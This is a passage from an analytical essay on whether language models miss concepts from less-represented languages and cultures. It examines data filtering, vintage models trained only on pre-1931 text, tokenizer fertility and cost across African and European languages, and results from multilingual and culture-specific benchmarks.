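Newer collections cover many more languages. FineWeb-2 sorts its pages into 1,868 combinations of language and script, and *DCAD-2000* (2025) covers 2,282 languages, though it classifies only 155 of them as high- or medium-resource. Errors in identifying a page's language are hard to measure for smaller languages, which have few test examples. *CommonLID* (2026), a test of language detectors on web text, has 28,224 lines of Malay but only 62 of Kikuyu, which millions of Kenyans speak.

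Some developers keep only English text in their training data. Leon-Leee, in *about language distribution*, asked the maintainers of an open training collection which languages it contained. They replied that they had kept only web pages for which a language detector ranked English as the most likely language, with a score of at least 0.65. A page that switches between English and Tagalog, or one in a dialect far from standard English, could fall below that threshold even if most English speakers could follow it.

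Word lists have also skewed training data. In 2019, Google built a collection called C4 from a single Common Crawl snapshot and dropped any page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) cites Jesse Dodge and colleagues on demographic skew in filtered data. They reported in 2021 that Google's list had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. This happened because a page where lesbians discuss their lives, or a woman's account of being sexually harassed by her boss, may share words with pornography.

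*DCAD-2000* replaces hand-set filtering thresholds with anomaly detection. This should help with languages for which nobody has worked out good thresholds, but it could also throw out good but unusual writing.

Publishers now remove text as well. Li and colleagues found that pages from independent state-funded outlets fell several-fold in the English crawls from late 2024, which they attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. Pages from government-controlled outlets fell much less. The controlled outlets' share of state media pages in English was 39 percent in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. (Li and colleagues applied their 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent.)

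Machine translation can make a small language look better represented online than it is. When a company machine-translates its English website into Swahili, the web gains Swahili sentences but no ideas beyond those in the English. It may also gain mistakes. Google Translate, for example, produced a Hungarian sentence about an elder brother three years younger than the speaker, and anyone who published it would have added that error to some later model's training text.

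Other text written by AI has a similar effect, since it tends to repeat what earlier models already produce. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The figure was 32.8 percent for pages only in English and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. The non-English figure combines every other language, from German to Hausa, and does not count translations separately, so we can infer little from it about any small language. The difference between types of website is more worrying, because small communities are likely to use their own vocabulary on the least-linked websites, which include personal sites and local organizations. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages from those websites, but on only 11.6 percent of pages from the most-linked ones.

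### What carries over between languages

A model can have a concept in a language even if its training data includes very little text in that language. Suppose the data includes a hundred thousand English pages about malaria and fifty in Hausa. Predicting the text in either language requires much the same information about mosquitoes, fever and treatment, so training can reuse the internal features that developed from the English pages. The model then mainly has to learn from the Hausa pages how Hausa words connect to those features, which takes much less text than learning about malaria from scratch. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Shared intermediate steps like those Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku would make it possible.

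Transfer between languages weakens one of Khanna and Li's examples. They argue that if isiZulu training text has no terms for dinosaurs or evolution, a model will struggle to support scientific discussion in isiZulu. But the model can learn about dinosaurs from English and describe them in isiZulu with a phrase or a borrowed word. Zulu students would still lack a standard term, but that is a gap in vocabulary, since the model has the concept.

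Transfer between languages helps most with concepts that dominant groups already have. If Zulu relatives have an obligation to one another that hardly anyone has described in a larger language, the model has no well-developed features to connect to the isiZulu pages about it. It has to learn the obligation from those few pages alone or attach the Zulu word to the nearest English idea.

Even facts that a model has learned do not always carry over from one language to another. Uzor and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions about Igbo culture better in Igbo than in English, but they did not control what the model had learned or in which language. A cleaner test would add invented facts to the training text in one language only, then ask about them in another.

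A language's share of the web is therefore a rough guide at best to which concepts a model lacks. The relevant quantity is how much text uses the concept, across all languages, and language shares don't measure that.

### Models with no text from after 1930

For most concepts, it is impossible to be sure that the training text never mentions them. Vintage models, which are trained only on old text, come close to an exception. Text from before 1931, for example, should not describe anything people thought of later.

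Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, with the same design and the same amount of computation.

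The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge questions. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that difference. Levine and colleagues suspect poor scans and the different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. In a separate experiment, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on the same works transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

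In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They described historical events to several vintage models and asked for the year and an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and at least one correct detail that was not in the question, while the looser standard required only the detail.

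| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, looser | Events after the cutoff, looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before post-training | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after post-training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before post-training | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, after post-training on the larger of two sets | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |

These results are relevant to small languages, most of which have far less than 54 billion tokens of text. TypewriterLM writes readable English, yet it met the strict standard for only one in sixteen events important enough for a Wikipedia timeline. Its size and the quality of the scans must account for some of this. But a model may learn to write a language fluently from a modest amount of text while learning few of the facts in it, so fluent Hausa is poor evidence that a model has learned much about Hausa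 life.

Post-training also raised talkie's strict score nearly twelvefold, though Levine and colleagues used two modern Claude models in the process, which may have passed on some facts. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only answers made from the words of old documents, and TypewriterLM's score still rose from 0.9 to 6.2 percent. Much of the knowledge was therefore probably already in the models before post-training but did not appear in their answers. A wrong answer, even from a vintage model, does not prove that the training text lacked the right one.

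### Text that leaks in

Later text gets into these collections anyway. An earlier, smaller talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. An early version of TypewriterLM wrote that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. Luo and colleagues traced the likely source to a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* that discussed Martin Luther King. The filter let the volume in because the library's record gave its date as 1789, the year the series began.

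Leaks like this are a particular problem for testing social concepts. Events have dates, so a leak is easy to detect when a model describes an event from after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues point out that leaked social values are harder to detect. If TypewriterLM produced text condemning segregation, the source could be the stray volume or abolitionist books that belong in the collection.

A language model's answer can also omit a meaning that the model probably learned. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define nine words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. It described "train" as carriages behind a locomotive, but it described "matches" as the act of matching things and left out the kind that lights a fire. Those matches were in common use long before 1913, so its training text almost certainly mentioned them. A researcher who relied on that single answer could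 have recorded the second meaning as missing from the model.

### The computer and the lung

In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) use the mistakes of a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875 as evidence about how people in the past thought. When they prompted it with the word "computer", it continued with a description of an enlarged right lung "infiltrated with pus". They propose that the model associated computers with calculation, calculation with statistics, statistics with records of births and deaths, and those records with diseased lungs. On this reading, the model linked an unfamiliar machine to ideas that Victorians had available.

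They give no evidence that the model followed this chain. The word "calculation" appears in their interpretation but not in the output they quote. A simpler explanation is that the model had few associations with "computer" and continued with a common kind of Victorian text, medical writing, which made up 7.4 percent of its training documents. Victorians used "computer" for a person who did calculations, so a model that had learned their concept should have described a clerk. The model is also weak, and in Luo and colleagues' test it gave no strictly correct answer about any event before 1875.

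Grigorian and Yaghoobian could test their interpretation by giving the model a made-up word in the same prompts. If "blicket" produced diseased lungs about as often as the original word, the association with calculation would not explain the result.

### Learning Python from examples

A model can also learn something new from a description or examples in the prompt. The prompt changes the model's activations, and therefore its answer, but not its parameters, so the effect ends with the conversation.

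Levine and colleagues tested this with Python, a programming language from 1991. They put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt and gave talkie and other vintage models short programming problems from a standard test called HumanEval. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. This is generous. If a model has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem at least once is

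1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so it would get credit for 63 percent of such problems.

The vintage models still did far worse than models trained on the modern web, which includes a lot of code, although larger vintage models did somewhat better. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt. When the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

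Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. That seems fair, but people had been writing about ciphers and subtraction for centuries before 1931, so talkie only had to pick up from the prompt a new notation for an operation it could already have learned. The result fits the view that a model can learn a concept from a description if it already has the parts, and it gives little reason to think that a model of this size can do more. Larger models trained on modern text might do much better, but it is harder to rule out that they had already learned the concept.

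### A test with sexual harassment

Programming is very different from the concepts in this debate. Levine and colleagues do not report testing talkie on a social concept that emerged after its cutoff, and Luo and colleagues do not report such a test for TypewriterLM. Sexual harassment would be a good concept to test. Lin Farley's group named it in 1975, but writers before 1931 had described employers who "took liberties" with women on their staff, so talkie should have some of the ideas that make up the concept.

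The researchers would first search the training text for the phrase and for later legal language, and remove any document that contained either. They would use the version of talkie from before post-training, since the modern models used in post-training certainly have the concept. Then they would write several dozen short cases set in offices and shops of the 1920s. Some cases would involve harassment, including a few less typical examples. Others would be near misses, such as a manager who is rude to everybody or a courtship that both people welcome. For each case, the researchers would ask the model whether the employee had a good reason to quit and whether the employer had done a wrong that the law ought to address.

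Talkie would judge the cases once without help and once after a short description of the concept under a made-up name. The description would have to leave out the answers to the cases. A third run would use an equally long description of something irrelevant, in case any extra text improves the answers. The modern twin would judge the same cases without help. The share of the gap that the description closes would be

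(talkie with the description − talkie without it) / (twin − talkie without it)

If talkie got 50 percent right without the description and 74 percent with it, and the twin got 80 percent, the description would have closed 24 points of the 30-point gap, or 80 percent of it.

The twin might also do better just because its training text is cleaner. To check, the researchers could include cases of breach of promise, the old legal wrong of backing out of an engagement to marry, which appears in plenty of text from before 1931. If talkie did worse than the twin by as much on those cases as on harassment, its results on harassment would not show that it lacked the concept.

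A failure could also come from who wrote the old books rather than when they wrote them. In the texts that Grigorian and Yaghoobian collected, masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one. Talkie's training text covers a later period, but it too may contain few accounts of office life by women who worked in offices.

If the description closed most of the gap, users could supply some missing concepts in conversation, though they would have to do so each time. But Carmita Wood could not have given the description to the benefits official, because nobody had written one. So the experiment should have one more condition, in which talkie reads several women's accounts of why they left their jobs instead of a description. The researchers would ask it what the accounts have in common, then give it the new cases. Farley's group was able to find what such accounts had in common, and a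 model that could do so too might help people form a concept that its training text had never contained.

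## Whether tokenization adds to the gap

Tokenizers split some languages into many more tokens than others. This makes a chatbot slower and more expensive for an Amharic speaker than for an English speaker. The extra splitting might also make concepts harder for models to learn. If so, scarce training text only partly explains why models do badly in small languages.

### How common words become single tokens

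Most developers make their list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, which *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes as a form of compression. In the simplest version, a program starts with single letters, counts how often each pair of neighboring letters appears in a sample of text, and joins the most common pair into a new token. It keeps counting and joining pairs until the list is as long as the developers want.

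Suppose the sample contains "the" ten times, "this" five times, "is" three times and the Hindi word *nani* twice. The first four merges are:

| Merge | Most common pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 15 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 10 | the |
| 3 | i + s | 8 | is |
| 4 | th + is | 5 | this |

All three English words are now single tokens. *Nani* is still four tokens, because each pair of letters in it occurs only twice, and it stays that way if the list is limited to four merges.

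Real token lists often have 100,000 to 260,000 entries. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units computers use to store text, instead of letters. An English letter takes one byte and an Amharic letter takes three, so a tokenizer with no Amharic merges would need three tokens for each Amharic letter.

### What one message costs

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured the fertility of 19 African languages with 11 tokenizers, using translations of the same sentences. Every language had higher fertility than English with every tokenizer.

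The table shows what this means for someone who sends GPT-5 a message of 1,000 words and gets 1,000 words back. At the prices Somide used, a million tokens cost $2.50 to read and $10 to write. In English, the message and the reply each take 1,000 × 1.22 = 1,220 tokens, so the exchange costs 1,220 × ($2.50 + $10) / 1,000,000, or about 1.5 cents. The fourth column shows how many words fit into 128,000 tokens of context, the text a model can take into account at once. The last column is based on a writing speed of 100 tokens per second.

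| Language | Tokens per word | Price of the exchange | Words that fit in the context | Time to write the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.5 cents | 105,108 | 12 seconds |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 2.1 cents | 77,821 | 16 seconds |
| Bambara, Latin alphabet | 2.41 | 3.0 cents | 53,033 | 24 seconds |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 3.4 cents | 46,565 | 27 seconds |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 11.2 cents | 14,272 | 90 seconds |
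| Bambara, N'Ko alphabet | 10.86 | 13.6 cents | 11,781 | 109 seconds |

Bambara sentences with the same meaning take more than four times as many tokens in N'Ko, a West African alphabet, as in Latin letters.

These figures assume that every language needs 1,000 words for the same message, but some need fewer. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, mention a single Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". If Zulu needed only 700 words for a message that takes 1,000 in English, the message would take 1,925 tokens, or 1.6 times as many as in English instead of 2.3 times. Somide treats the ratio of fertilities as the ratio of costs, so the study probably overstates the cost for languages with long words. Arnett and colleagues avoid the problem by counting all the tokens in a translated text instead of the tokens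 per word.

Fertility also varies among European languages. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, which covers 25 despite its title, Ovcharov (2026) found that average fertility across six tokenizers was 1.23 for English and about 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. Ukrainian averaged 2.66 and Polish 2.25, though their grammars are similarly complex. Ovcharov attributes the difference partly to a shortage of Ukrainian training text.

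The choice of tokenizer also matters a great deal. Llama 3.3 splits the Ukrainian word for "entrepreneurship" into three tokens and Qwen3 into nine, although Qwen3 has the larger vocabulary. According to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. People who run one of those free models on their own computers to save money would lose some of the savings when they use it in Bengali.

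In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same content could take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Some of the worst cases have since improved. Somide calculated that the average fertility (tokens per word) of Amharic and Tigrinya fell from 9.26 times that of English in Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.24 times in Llama 4.

### Whether twice the tokens cost four times as much to train on

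Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, claim that doubling a language's fertility quadruples the cost of training a model on it. They reason that the cost of a transformer grows with the square of the length of the text. But only one part of the computation grows that fast, namely attention, in which the model compares each token with the others. The rest handles each token separately, so its cost grows in proportion to length. For *n* tokens and a list of *d* activations per token, the cost of one layer is roughly

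24*nd*² + 4*n*²*d*

where the second term is attention. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 8,192 activations per token. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the first term is then 12 times the second, so the total is 12 + 1 = 13 units. If the same text took twice as many tokens, the total would be 24 + 4 = 28 units, or about 2.2 times as much.

Even that is too high for most training, because developers usually cut text into sequences of a fixed length. Arnett and Bergen (2024) point out in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* that more tokens then mean more sequences, and twice as many sequences cost twice as much. Lundin and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B would cost $105 million in English and $420 million in a language with twice the fertility, but the second figure should be about $210 million.

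Developers often decide how many tokens to train on rather than how much text. If a language needs twice as many tokens per word, the same number of tokens covers half as much text and so includes half as many uses of each concept. This matters most for languages with plenty of text. For a language like Twi, a developer can probably train on everything available, and the model will still have too little to learn from.

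### Fertility and accuracy

Lundin and colleagues also provide the main evidence that fertility affects what models can do. They used multiple-choice questions on mathematics, general facts, geography, economics and law, translated into 16 African languages. For each of ten models and each subject, they checked whether accuracy was lower in languages with higher fertility.

Accuracy was lower where fertility, the number of tokens per word, was higher in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The relationship was statistically significant in only 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. Among the 24, fertility explained 24 to 52 percent of the variance in accuracy. The slope was steepest for Llama 3.1 405B on economics, where each additional token per word was associated with a drop of 18.5 percentage points.

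Scarce training text could produce this pattern even if tokenization had no effect. A language that is rare in the tokenizer's training sample gets few merges, which raises its fertility. It is usually also rare in the model's training text, which lowers accuracy. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of fertility from that of scarce text.

Somide compared fertility with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and found a correlation of 0.039, which is practically zero. GPT-4o averaged 59.3 percent in Amharic, which had by far the highest fertility, but 37.0 percent in Wolof, whose fertility was only 1.52 times that of English. Somide thinks GPT-4o had learned from much more Amharic text than Wolof text.

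The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lundin and colleagues also found little evidence of an effect for GPT-4o, with a significant result in only one of five subjects. Somide's 15 languages included only one with very high fertility, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Somide also suggests that builders can switch to a more efficient tokenizer without a predictable loss of quality. But a user who switches tokenizers has to switch models too, and a correlation across languages is weak evidence of which model is better.

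Language models tend to do worse in languages like Turkish, which build long words from many separate parts, than in languages like English. Arnett and Bergen found evidence against a popular explanation, that tokenizers cut these long words in the wrong places. Across 22 languages, the cuts matched the boundaries between meaningful parts more often in the Turkish-like languages (66.3 percent of the time) than in the others (53.3 percent). A larger comparison found no link between how many tokens a language's text took and how well the model predicted it.

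The amount of training text explained more. The same content takes up more bytes in some languages than in others, so a megabyte of one may contain much less information than a megabyte of another. When Arnett and Bergen examined models whose training text had been adjusted for this, they no longer found a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of language.

This is good evidence that long words are not a problem in themselves. It doesn't show what happens to Amharic in a commercial model, because each of these small models had a tokenizer made for its own language. The Turkish-like languages needed only 3.5 percent more tokens on average, far less than the gap between Amharic and English in GPT-5.

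### Pronouns in pieces

The best evidence that tokenization itself can do harm comes from English. Some nonbinary people use neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe" and "xem". *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) found that a common tokenizer used 1.87 tokens per word for neopronouns and 1.20 for the forms of "he" and "she". The tokenizer kept "him" whole but split "xem" into "x" and "em", which also occur in many unrelated words.

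Researchers trained a small model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had changed some of the pronouns to forms of "xe". One version kept the usual tokens, while the other had a new single token for each form. Because both versions learned from the same biographies, a shortage of text can't explain the difference between them. In the test, the model read a statement of a person's pronouns and then filled a gap in the next sentence.

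| Version of the model | Correct pronoun for people who use "xe" |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.7% |
| Extra training, usual tokens | 14.5% |
| Extra training, whole tokens | 37.8% |
| Whole tokens, with only the token table trained | 53.6% |

In the last version, which worked best, Ovalle and colleagues trained only the model's token table, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. The model had apparently learned how pronouns work from "he" and "she" and mainly needed a usable entry for the new word. With the usual tokens, the same kind of training reached only 16.8 percent accuracy. In the most successful version, however, accuracy for "he" fell from 96.8 to 85.0 percent.

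This model had only 70 million parameters, and much larger ones seem to handle fragments well. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet a similar test with eight sets of neopronouns. Both scored at least 92 percent on every set without seeing any examples, though their tokenizers almost certainly still split rare forms like "xemself". DeepSeek-V3 scored only 46.5 percent for "xe", but it scored even lower for "he", at 21.0 percent, so the problem was probably the format of the test. With a few examples in the prompt, it reached 92.6 percent for "xe".

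Filling in a missing pronoun right after reading someone's pronouns is fairly easy, though. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that many models, especially older and smaller ones, still replaced neopronouns with "he" or "she" when they continued a text. Splitting neopronouns into fragments may contribute to this, but so may how often "he" or "she" comes next in ordinary sentences. A model can also choose "xe" correctly by following a rule of grammar, without having learned anything about being nonbinary.

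### Making tokenizers fairer

One remedy changes how the program picks each merge. At each step, Foroutan and colleagues find the language that takes the most tokens for the same content, then make the most common merge in that language. In the *nani* example, if the measure were tokens per word, Hindi would get the first and third merges and English the second and fourth. *Nani* would take two tokens instead of four. "The" would still take one, but "this" would take three and "is" two.

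This almost eliminated the differences in token counts across 30 languages. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens, fell from 0.064 to 0.007. Foroutan and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter models with an ordinary tokenizer and with one that used the new rule for half its merges. Accuracy was higher with the second tokenizer in 14 languages, lower in 6 and the same in 2, but most of the differences were smaller than the margin of error.

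Fairer token counts did not noticeably improve the models, although the models were too weak for a demanding test. In Bengali, for example, they scored between 23 and 25 percent, and guessing would give 25. The tokenizers may also have been too similar, since the ordinary one already had a low Gini coefficient.

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a larger experiment that compared 54 tokenizers while keeping the model design, training text and number of training tokens the same. The choice of tokenizer affected every language, but it most affected those with the least training text. When the researchers built the tokenizer from a sample with more text in those languages, however, the models got worse at predicting text in them.

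That looks like the opposite of what happened with "xe". This may be because a whole word is rarer than its fragments, so a model trained on very little text sees each whole-word token fewer times. Ovalle and colleagues' model learned its new tokens from tens of thousands of biographies, while the text available in a small language may contain only a few dozen uses of a word. This fits the conclusion stated in the title of *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026).

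Another idea is to skip merges and give the model raw bytes. Ovcharov writes that this eliminates the disparity in fertility, but the disparity then comes from how many bytes each language needs. The same content takes 3.51 times as many bytes in Burmese as in English, and 3.94 times as many in Shan, another language of Myanmar, according to figures that Arnett and colleagues cite. Working with single-language tokenizers, they made token counts much more equal by choosing a different vocabulary size for each language. Allowing tokens to run across spaces, so that a common phrase could become one token, also made the counts much more equal. They didn't train any models with these tokenizers, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

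Developers can also fix tokenization after a model is trained. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added tokens for characters that the tokenizer had been splitting in 12 languages. They ran the same text through a small Llama model with the original tokens and with the new, shorter sequence, and found that the last-layer activations were often similar. In those cases, the model had probably already been combining the pieces, and the splitting had mostly made the text slower and more expensive to process.

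### Whether a tokenizer can remove a concept

When a word contained a character outside their vocabulary, some older tokenizers replaced it with an "unknown" marker. Two different words could then become identical, and no amount of training on that text could recover the difference. Tokenizers that start from bytes avoid this problem because they can represent any word in any script, even if inefficiently.

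Splitting a term into several tokens does not remove its concept either. "Sexual harassment" normally takes at least two tokens, and "the day after tomorrow" takes about four, but nobody thinks models lack these concepts for that reason. A model can learn what a sequence of tokens means if it sees the sequence often enough. Splitting makes this harder mainly when the sequence is rare, so it adds to the effect of scarce text and is unlikely to create a gap by itself.

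Tokenization can also make a known concept harder to use. If a user explains an Amharic concept to GPT-5 in Amharic, the explanation takes up several times as much of the context as it would in English, and the user has to repeat it in every new conversation. Writing a fragmented word also requires several correct predictions in a row. If a model had a 95 percent chance of getting each token of a four-token word right, it would write the whole word correctly only 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, of the time. This might partly explain why models failed to write some kinship terms that they recognized in a list, though nobody seems to have checked whether the terms they missed had more tokens.

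Ovalle and colleagues' method could show whether fragmentation affects the concept or only the word. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same Hindi text, one that has a single token for *mama*, a mother's brother, and one that splits the word into pieces. They would then ask both copies, without using the word, which uncle should bring gifts before a wedding. If the copy with the single token wrote *mama* more reliably but answered the wedding question no better, tokenization would have affected the name but not the concept.

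## What tests of cultural knowledge and norms show

Hardly anyone has tested models as carefully as the question about which uncle should bring the wedding gifts would require. Most of the evidence on how models handle less represented cultures comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers put to many models so that they can compare the scores. Three kinds are relevant here:

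1. Translated exams ask the same questions in many languages, usually starting from English. They measure how well a model can use each language.
2. Native tests consist of questions that local people wrote in their own language. They measure whether a model knows what those people know.
3. Conduct tests describe a social situation and ask what someone should do or how people would judge it. They can measure whether a model applies a norm that nobody has mentioned.

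### Translated exams

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended a well-known set of English multiple-choice exam questions to 42 languages. According to *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025), people also marked which questions depended on culture. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0 percent on the test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), across languages that included Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. But a model with that average could still score only 60 percent in one language if it averaged 94.8 in the other 41.

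A model that correctly answers a question about American law in Igbo can read Igbo and has learned some American law, but even a perfect score on such questions would be little evidence that it has learned Igbo concepts.

*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning built by more than 350 researchers, includes 103 questions translated into 131 language varieties. Native speakers corrected the translations and found several mismatches between languages. At least 25 of the varieties use one verb for both "melt" and "dissolve", which spoiled a question about sugar, so the team removed it from every language. The team also removed two questions about compass directions from the Ekpeye version because the Ekpeye-speaking contributor reported that Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no terms for north, south, east or west.

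Removing questions that do not translate well makes scores easier to compare across languages, but the remaining questions test ideas that all the languages can express. A translated exam therefore reveals less about concepts that do not carry over as researchers remove such questions more carefully.

On these questions, the gap between languages has almost closed for the best models. In 125 of the 131 varieties, at least one model scored 90 percent or more. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. The gap is wider for models that people can download and run themselves. The best of these, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1 percent in European languages and 60.5 percent in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa.

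### Questions that local people wrote

The other part of *Global PIQA* has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties. Native speakers, mostly researchers in language technology, wrote nearly all the questions from scratch. About 60 percent involve things like local food, customs and sayings. One group spent a month adapting sentences they heard from family and friends. Another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents.

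The translated questions have four possible answers and the native ones have two, so guessing earns 25 percent on one and 50 percent on the other. The correction for guessing from the kinship test, in a more general form, makes the two scores easier to compare:

corrected score = (score − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

These are the best scores that any model achieved in six of the hardest languages:

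| Language | Translated | Native | Translated, corrected | Native, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 11% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |

Even the best model could barely handle Ekpeye, so its score in that language doesn't show which concepts it has. In Lingala and Malagasy, however, models reasoned well about things that people everywhere know but did much worse on questions that local people chose. The drop is about 20 points in the raw scores and more than 40 after the correction. We would expect such a drop if a model had learned a language without learning much about its speakers' lives. But 100 questions is a small sample, and some contributors wrote harder questions than others. The Isoko questions, for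 example, seem to have been easy.

For a much larger test, *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school, professional and license exams in 91 languages, 32 of them African. They used GPT-5.5 to translate each question into English and to sort the questions by the kind of knowledge they required. "Universal" questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics. "Documented" questions concern facts about a place that English reference works cover, such as a major war. "Local" questions concern topics that mainly local sources cover, such as folk customs and traditional instruments. The table omits a fourth group, on matters that vary by country, such as speed limits.

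| Model | Universal: own language / English | Documented: own language / English | Local: own language / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% / 75.5% | 86.4% / 81.7% | 75.2% / 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% / 76.0% | 86.1% / 82.5% | 72.5% / 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% / 76.0% | 83.3% / 82.2% | 67.0% / 60.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% / 72.1% | 80.0% / 77.9% | 57.0% / 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% / 53.8% | 38.4% / 57.6% | 29.5% / 35.4% |

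Every model did worse on local questions than on documented ones. When the questions were in the original language, the commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the local ones. So the remaining gap for the best models comes more from missing knowledge about the people who speak a language than from difficulty with the language itself.

The commercial models also did better on local questions in the original language than in English. The local language may draw out knowledge that English does not, as it did for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Igbo study, but translation explains part of the gap. Gemini 3.5 Flash also lost 5.6 points in English on universal questions, which should not depend on local knowledge. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the benchmark, and a grammar question can stop making sense when translated into English. Subtracting those 5.6 points from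 the 11.9 that Gemini 3.5 Flash lost on local questions leaves 6.3. The same calculation gives 6.4 for GPT-5.5 and 5.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures probably still overstate how much knowledge the local language draws out, since local terms are the hardest to translate and nobody checked all the translations.

Romanou and colleagues also looked for questions on which their models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language. These "knowledge-dark" questions made up 13.6 percent of the documented and local ones. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Romanou and colleagues think the models most plausibly lack these facts. That may be true of most of them, but 19 of the 23 models were open-weight, many of them small. A question that all four commercial models got right and every other model missed would still count as dark, because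 only 17 percent of the models would be correct, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Mistakes in the answer key would also make a question look dark.

The sorting also has a weakness, because it relied on GPT-5.5 to label a question local if it judged that English sources cover the subject poorly. Two human annotators checked 100 of the labels and agreed with about 80 percent, but they were AI experts working from English translations, not people from the communities concerned.

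### Two scores for India

The design of a native test can matter as much as the model. On MILU, a multiple-choice test in ten Indian languages and English, Anthropic reports 93.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test in which models instead write their own answers. For this test, 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, counting English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The experts included a Telugu screenwriter, a Kannada dictionary editor and a professor of Odishan temple architecture. For each question, they listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. Another model checks the answer against this list.

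When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 scored 34.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3, according to the Indian exam-preparation site Adda247. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.1.

OpenAI kept only IndQA questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so the scores had to be low at first. They do not mean that GPT-5 had learned about a third of Indian culture. OpenAI warns that this selection may put its own models at a disadvantage, and that scores in different languages are not comparable because the questions differ. IndQA is useful for tracking improvement over time and finding particular gaps, but it does not measure the size of the overall gap.

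### The taxi driver's offer

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people refuse things they may want and make offers they expect others to refuse. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow it.

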